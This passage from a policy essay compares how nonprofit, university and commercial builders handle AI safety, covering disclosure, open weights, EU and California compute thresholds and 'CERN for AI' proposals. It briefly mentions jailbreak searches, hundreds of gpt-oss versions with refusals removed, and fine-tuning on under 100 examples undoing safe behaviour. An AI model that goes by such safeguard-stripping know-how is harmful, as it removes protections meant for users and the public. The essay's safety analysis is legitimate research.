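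The argument that the mandate explains the differences fits disclosure best. Every nonprofit or university project in the table after GPT-2 published or documented its training data, and none of the three recent commercial releases did. IBM's record transparency score shows that a company can be as open as these projects, but few companies have tried.

Publishing everything about a model does not ensure that anyone can use it. Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, imagine an organisation that releases a language model for a minority dialect, with its weights, code and training data, hoping that local teachers and developers will adapt it. They may lack the computing power, or not know that "open source" means they are allowed to change the model. They may also adapt it once and then have no money to maintain their version. Paris and Rismani therefore want to judge openness by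 what the intended users can actually do.

The same test applies to safety. Goodfire had the specialists and computing power to trace a fault in Olmo, but a small business that builds a chatbot on SEA-LION probably has neither.

Restraint is the hardest of the three to judge because noncommercial builders have rarely had a model more dangerous than the ones companies already offered, so they have had little to hold back. Most recent examples come from companies. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, and OpenAI delayed gpt-oss and twice paused training. Because noncommercial builders have had so few occasions for restraint, this imbalance is only weak evidence against the argument that profit prevents it.

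The best evidence comes from 2019, when nonprofits were close to the frontier. OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit, and researchers at Ai2 held back language models that year, but so did two companies. This suggests that the decision to hold back a model depended more on its perceived danger than on the developer's legal form.

Getting rid of investors also does not get rid of deadlines, as BigScience's curtailed privacy work and Apertus's unfinished tests showed.

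### Weak models, open weights and small budgets

Low capability probably explains most of the missing weapons and hacking tests for BLOOM, GPT-NeoX-20B and Olmo, since weak models are of little use to an attacker. It is a weaker explanation for Falcon-180B, which was among the strongest open-weight models of its time.

Low capability is also a poor reason to neglect ordinary harms. A weak model can still write propaganda, and Apertus leaked confidential records in the Idiap study.

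A builder that releases open weights cannot recall the model, monitor its use or take most kinds of action against abusive users. It can still test the model before release, which matters more because there is no second chance. Petropoulos and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed appeared after OpenAI released it, so a useful test has to cover such versions too.

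Builders also choose whether to publish their weights, and a consortium founded for open science will nearly always do so. When such a builder cannot monitor misuse, the immediate cause is that it published its weights, but it did so because of its mandate. Openness is therefore only partly a rival explanation for the differences in safety practice, since it is also one way the mandate affects them.

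Money matters a great deal for the most expensive safety work. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 chip-hours searching for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol. At an assumed rental price of one dollar per chip-hour, the search would have cost about a quarter of the $2.75 million that Ai2 estimates for training its larger Olmo 3 Think model. Running a hosted service also provides information that is hard to buy. Tan and colleagues note that companies can learn from how people use their models, while the same information about open models is scattered among the many organisations that run them.

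Other safeguards are cheap, such as EleutherAI's biology filter and the last stage of Apertus's safety training. Tan and colleagues write that builders make critical safety decisions when they choose and clean the training data, before anyone can download the weights. Even a small builder has full control at that stage, so a tight budget is a weak reason for leaving hazardous material in the data.

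A large budget doesn't guarantee testing either. Alibaba could easily afford the tests that the Apertus team ran, but the Future of Life Institute's experts gave it a failing grade on risk assessment. Budget seems to limit how much a willing builder can test, but it is a poor guide to whether a builder is willing.

### What the law requires

The European Union and California both have laws on general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many different tasks. Both laws measure models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Neither law exempts an organization just for being a nonprofit.

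| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duties start at | About 10^23 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Strictest duties start at | More than 10^25, or when the Commission designates a model | More than 10^26, if the developer also has revenue above $500 million a year |
| Main safety duties at the strictest level | Test the model, including with simulated attacks; reduce serious risks; secure the weights | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments at release |
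| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Open models | Exempt from some paperwork below the strictest level | No exemption |

In the EU, every builder above the basic level must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also keep technical documents for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an open-source builder is exempt from the last three duties if it publishes the weights and lets anyone use, change and share the model without payment. BigScience forbade 13 uses in BLOOM's licence for safety, and a similar model with those restrictions might not qualify for the exemption.

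The exemption ends at the strictest level, where an open model must meet the same safety duties as a closed one. One of these duties, tracking serious incidents, is harder for the builder of a downloaded model, who depends on users to report them, than for a company that hosts its model and can check its own records.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, anyone who adapts another builder's model becomes responsible for it only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. This spares small developers a lot of paperwork. It also means that most projects like SEA-LION's newer versions would have no duties as model builders in the EU, even if the adaptation weakened the original model's refusals.

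California's SB 53 imposes its main duties only on large companies. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), says that legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that these companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold must report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and publish basic facts such as a model's intended uses. It doesn't have to publish a safety framework or risk assessments.

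California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in a way that would challenge some noncommercial builders. It lets a developer disregard information only if people can already get it in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". The Apertus team compared its model with the web and other open-weight models. If the definition applied to Apertus, only the comparison with the web would count. Excluding other models is the better rule, because otherwise each careless release would make the next one easier to justify.

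### What changed in 2026

The EU's July amendments to its AI Act delay many of the rules for high-risk uses of AI until 2027 and 2028 and give the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They did not change the 10^25 threshold, as the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 51* shows.

Enforcement matters more for model builders. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine builders up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Builders of models on the market before August 2025, such as BLOOM, have until August 2027 to comply.

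New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). California did not do so in September, but it passed two laws on independent AI auditors. One sets criteria for auditing organisations, and the other will bar unregistered auditors from certain audits starting in 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

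Federal law could replace much of this. A draft Senate bill would let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A House draft from June would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

### How close public models come to the thresholds

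A common rule of thumb estimates training compute from two numbers that open builders usually publish:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters and trained on about 366 billion tokens, which took 6 × (1.76 × 10^11) × (3.66 × 10^11), or about 4 × 10^23, operations. The version of Apertus with 70 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens, which took 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.7 × 10^13), or about 7 × 10^24, operations.

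| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate compute | Share of EU threshold (10^25) | Share of California threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's filtered models | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2 × 10^22 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 4 × 10^23 | 4% | 0.4% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1 × 10^24 | 12% | 1% |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7 × 10^24 | 71% | 7% |

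BLOOM has more than twice as many parameters as Apertus 70B but took about one eighteenth of the compute to train, because it trained on much less text. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to a model's legal position. The formula leaves out some post-training compute, so a builder near a threshold would need an exact count of the compute used.

Apertus is closer to the EU threshold than its modest abilities might suggest. The 70B model would cross the threshold if the builders trained it on another seven trillion tokens, and a 100-billion-parameter model would cross it with the same amount of training text as the current one. The team plans a more capable version 2.0 for 2027, which could make Apertus one of the first public projects with a legal duty to run the EU's safety tests. The Act would apply even though Switzerland is outside the EU, because it covers foreign builders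 that offer their models in the EU.

The Swiss team could argue that Apertus falls well short of the most advanced models, and the Commission could then release it from the extra duties. The threshold dates from 2023. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts expected tens of models to pass it within months. The Commission had not committed to changing it. France and Germany had wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A higher threshold would probably exempt Apertus from the extra duties too.

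These calculations show that law can explain only some of the differences. None of the models in the table crosses either safety threshold, so neither law required hazard tests of them, but the Apertus team ran its tests anyway. Companies also began testing for severe dangers before these laws applied. OpenAI published its GPT-4 tests in 2023, and the EU's duties for model builders started in August 2025. Ai2, EleutherAI and BigScience disclosed their data before anyone required it.

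Law explains future differences better than the mandate does. A commercial lab that stopped publishing its safety framework would now break California law, while Ai2 can continue without one. The gap in testing could therefore widen even if neither kind of builder changes its values.

### Should small open builders meet frontier-lab standards?

The argument for equal standards is that a harmful model is no less harmful to its victims because a charity built it, and nobody can recall weights after a mistake. Petropoulos and colleagues object that each developer now decides for itself whether an open model is safe to publish. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss after concluding that it was no more dangerous than other available models, a baseline that shifts as new models are released. Petropoulos and colleagues call for shared standards with stricter conditions for more capable models, and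 suggest that some future weights should go only to verified users for approved purposes.

Opponents can point out that frontier safety practice developed at companies with large budgets and hosted products. Many of its tools, such as live classifiers, account bans and staged access, don't work for a university that releases its model as a downloadable file. Requiring them would in effect forbid open release and leave model building to the companies whose models are hardest for outsiders to inspect.

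Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Security practices in AI development* that training a model on people's preferences adapts it to a job but cannot guarantee safety, because people's judgments are incomplete and nobody can foresee every harmful request. In their view, red-teaming cannot guarantee it either, because even a simple computer program has too many possible paths to test them all, and a language model is far less predictable. Fewer than 100 training examples can also undo a model's good behaviour.

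Spelda and Stritecky conclude that companies' safety claims rest partly on routines that manage public unease about closed, for-profit AI. In their view, these routines support product development and give the public too little say in what counts as safe. If they are right, it would be odd to hold public projects to the same routines. Those projects might do better by letting more people take part. BigScience's open working groups and the survey on the Swiss charter are modest examples of such participation.

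This criticism is strong against refusal training but weaker against tests of dangerous capabilities. The Apertus team removed the model's refusals before testing whether it could help make a weapon, so the test did not depend on the model behaving well. No test can prove that a model is safe, but a bad result can justify not releasing it. Wider participation doesn't replace such tests, since a thousand volunteers may never ask about nerve agents.

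The two sides are closer than they first appear. A fair rule would depend on what a model can do and how its builder releases it. It would not excuse builders for having good intentions or require monitoring they cannot do. For an open model well behind the frontier, that might mean filtering hazardous knowledge out of the training data, testing a copy that does not refuse requests, publishing the results and naming someone who can stop the release. The Swiss project already does most of this, except for the filtering, so the work is manageable for a publicly funded team. A volunteer group would probably need help from a government institute, as EleutherAI had from the UK's AISI.

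### If a public project reached the frontier

Several proposals would give a public institution the money to compete with the largest companies. Supporters often call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that many governments fund. The proposals differ on whether the institution would build models itself, which determines who would be responsible for the models' safety.

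The Centre for Future Generations published a blueprint in January 2025 for a European institution that would do its own research on trustworthy AI. It estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, roughly ten times what South Korea has set aside for its frontier programme. The next month, the European Commission announced a narrower plan, a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres, which it compared to a CERN for AI. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Computing centres would relieve the computing shortage that held back BigScience and Ai2, but each project that used them would still make its own safety decisions.

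Tan and colleagues want public money to pay for running models as well as training them. This would change safety practice, because a public institution that hosted its model would have the same means of controlling misuse as a commercial lab. But people might reasonably fear a government-funded service that monitors what they ask, so the service would need strict limits on who could see the records.

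A frontier project couldn't excuse limited testing as most noncommercial builders now can, because its models would be capable enough to need full hazard tests and it could afford them. EU law would require safety tests for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, even if the project published everything. California law might be more lenient, because its strictest duties depend on annual revenue and it doesn't specify whether grants or government contributions count. If they don't, a public lab could build one of the most powerful models in the world without having to publish a safety framework in California. Legislators could fix this by counting a developer's budget as well as its sales.

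An AI lab modeled on CERN would have the most difficulty withholding a dangerous model. CERN's founding convention bars it from work for military requirements and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. An AI lab with the same publication rule would have to publish a model with Mythos Preview's hacking skills or break its charter. Its founders would need to write an exception for dangerous models and decide who could invoke it.

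CERN faced this kind of decision before it started the Large Hadron Collider, when some people feared that the machine might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A group of physicists, mostly from CERN, reviewed the danger, and a committee of outside scientists endorsed their conclusion that the collider was safe. The physicists' best argument was that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without harm. There is no comparable natural evidence about advanced AI, so reviewers at an AI laboratory would have to rely much more on tests.

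The governments that paid for the lab would also expect results. If they funded it to catch up with American or Chinese companies, they would have much the same reason to hurry as investors do. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium to remove that pressure. A single international institution would develop the most advanced AI, and its members would ban everyone else from doing so. The lab could then pause without falling behind competitors. But the ban would need the agreement of countries that now treat AI as a strategic contest, and it would leave no independent competitor to expose the lab's mistakes.
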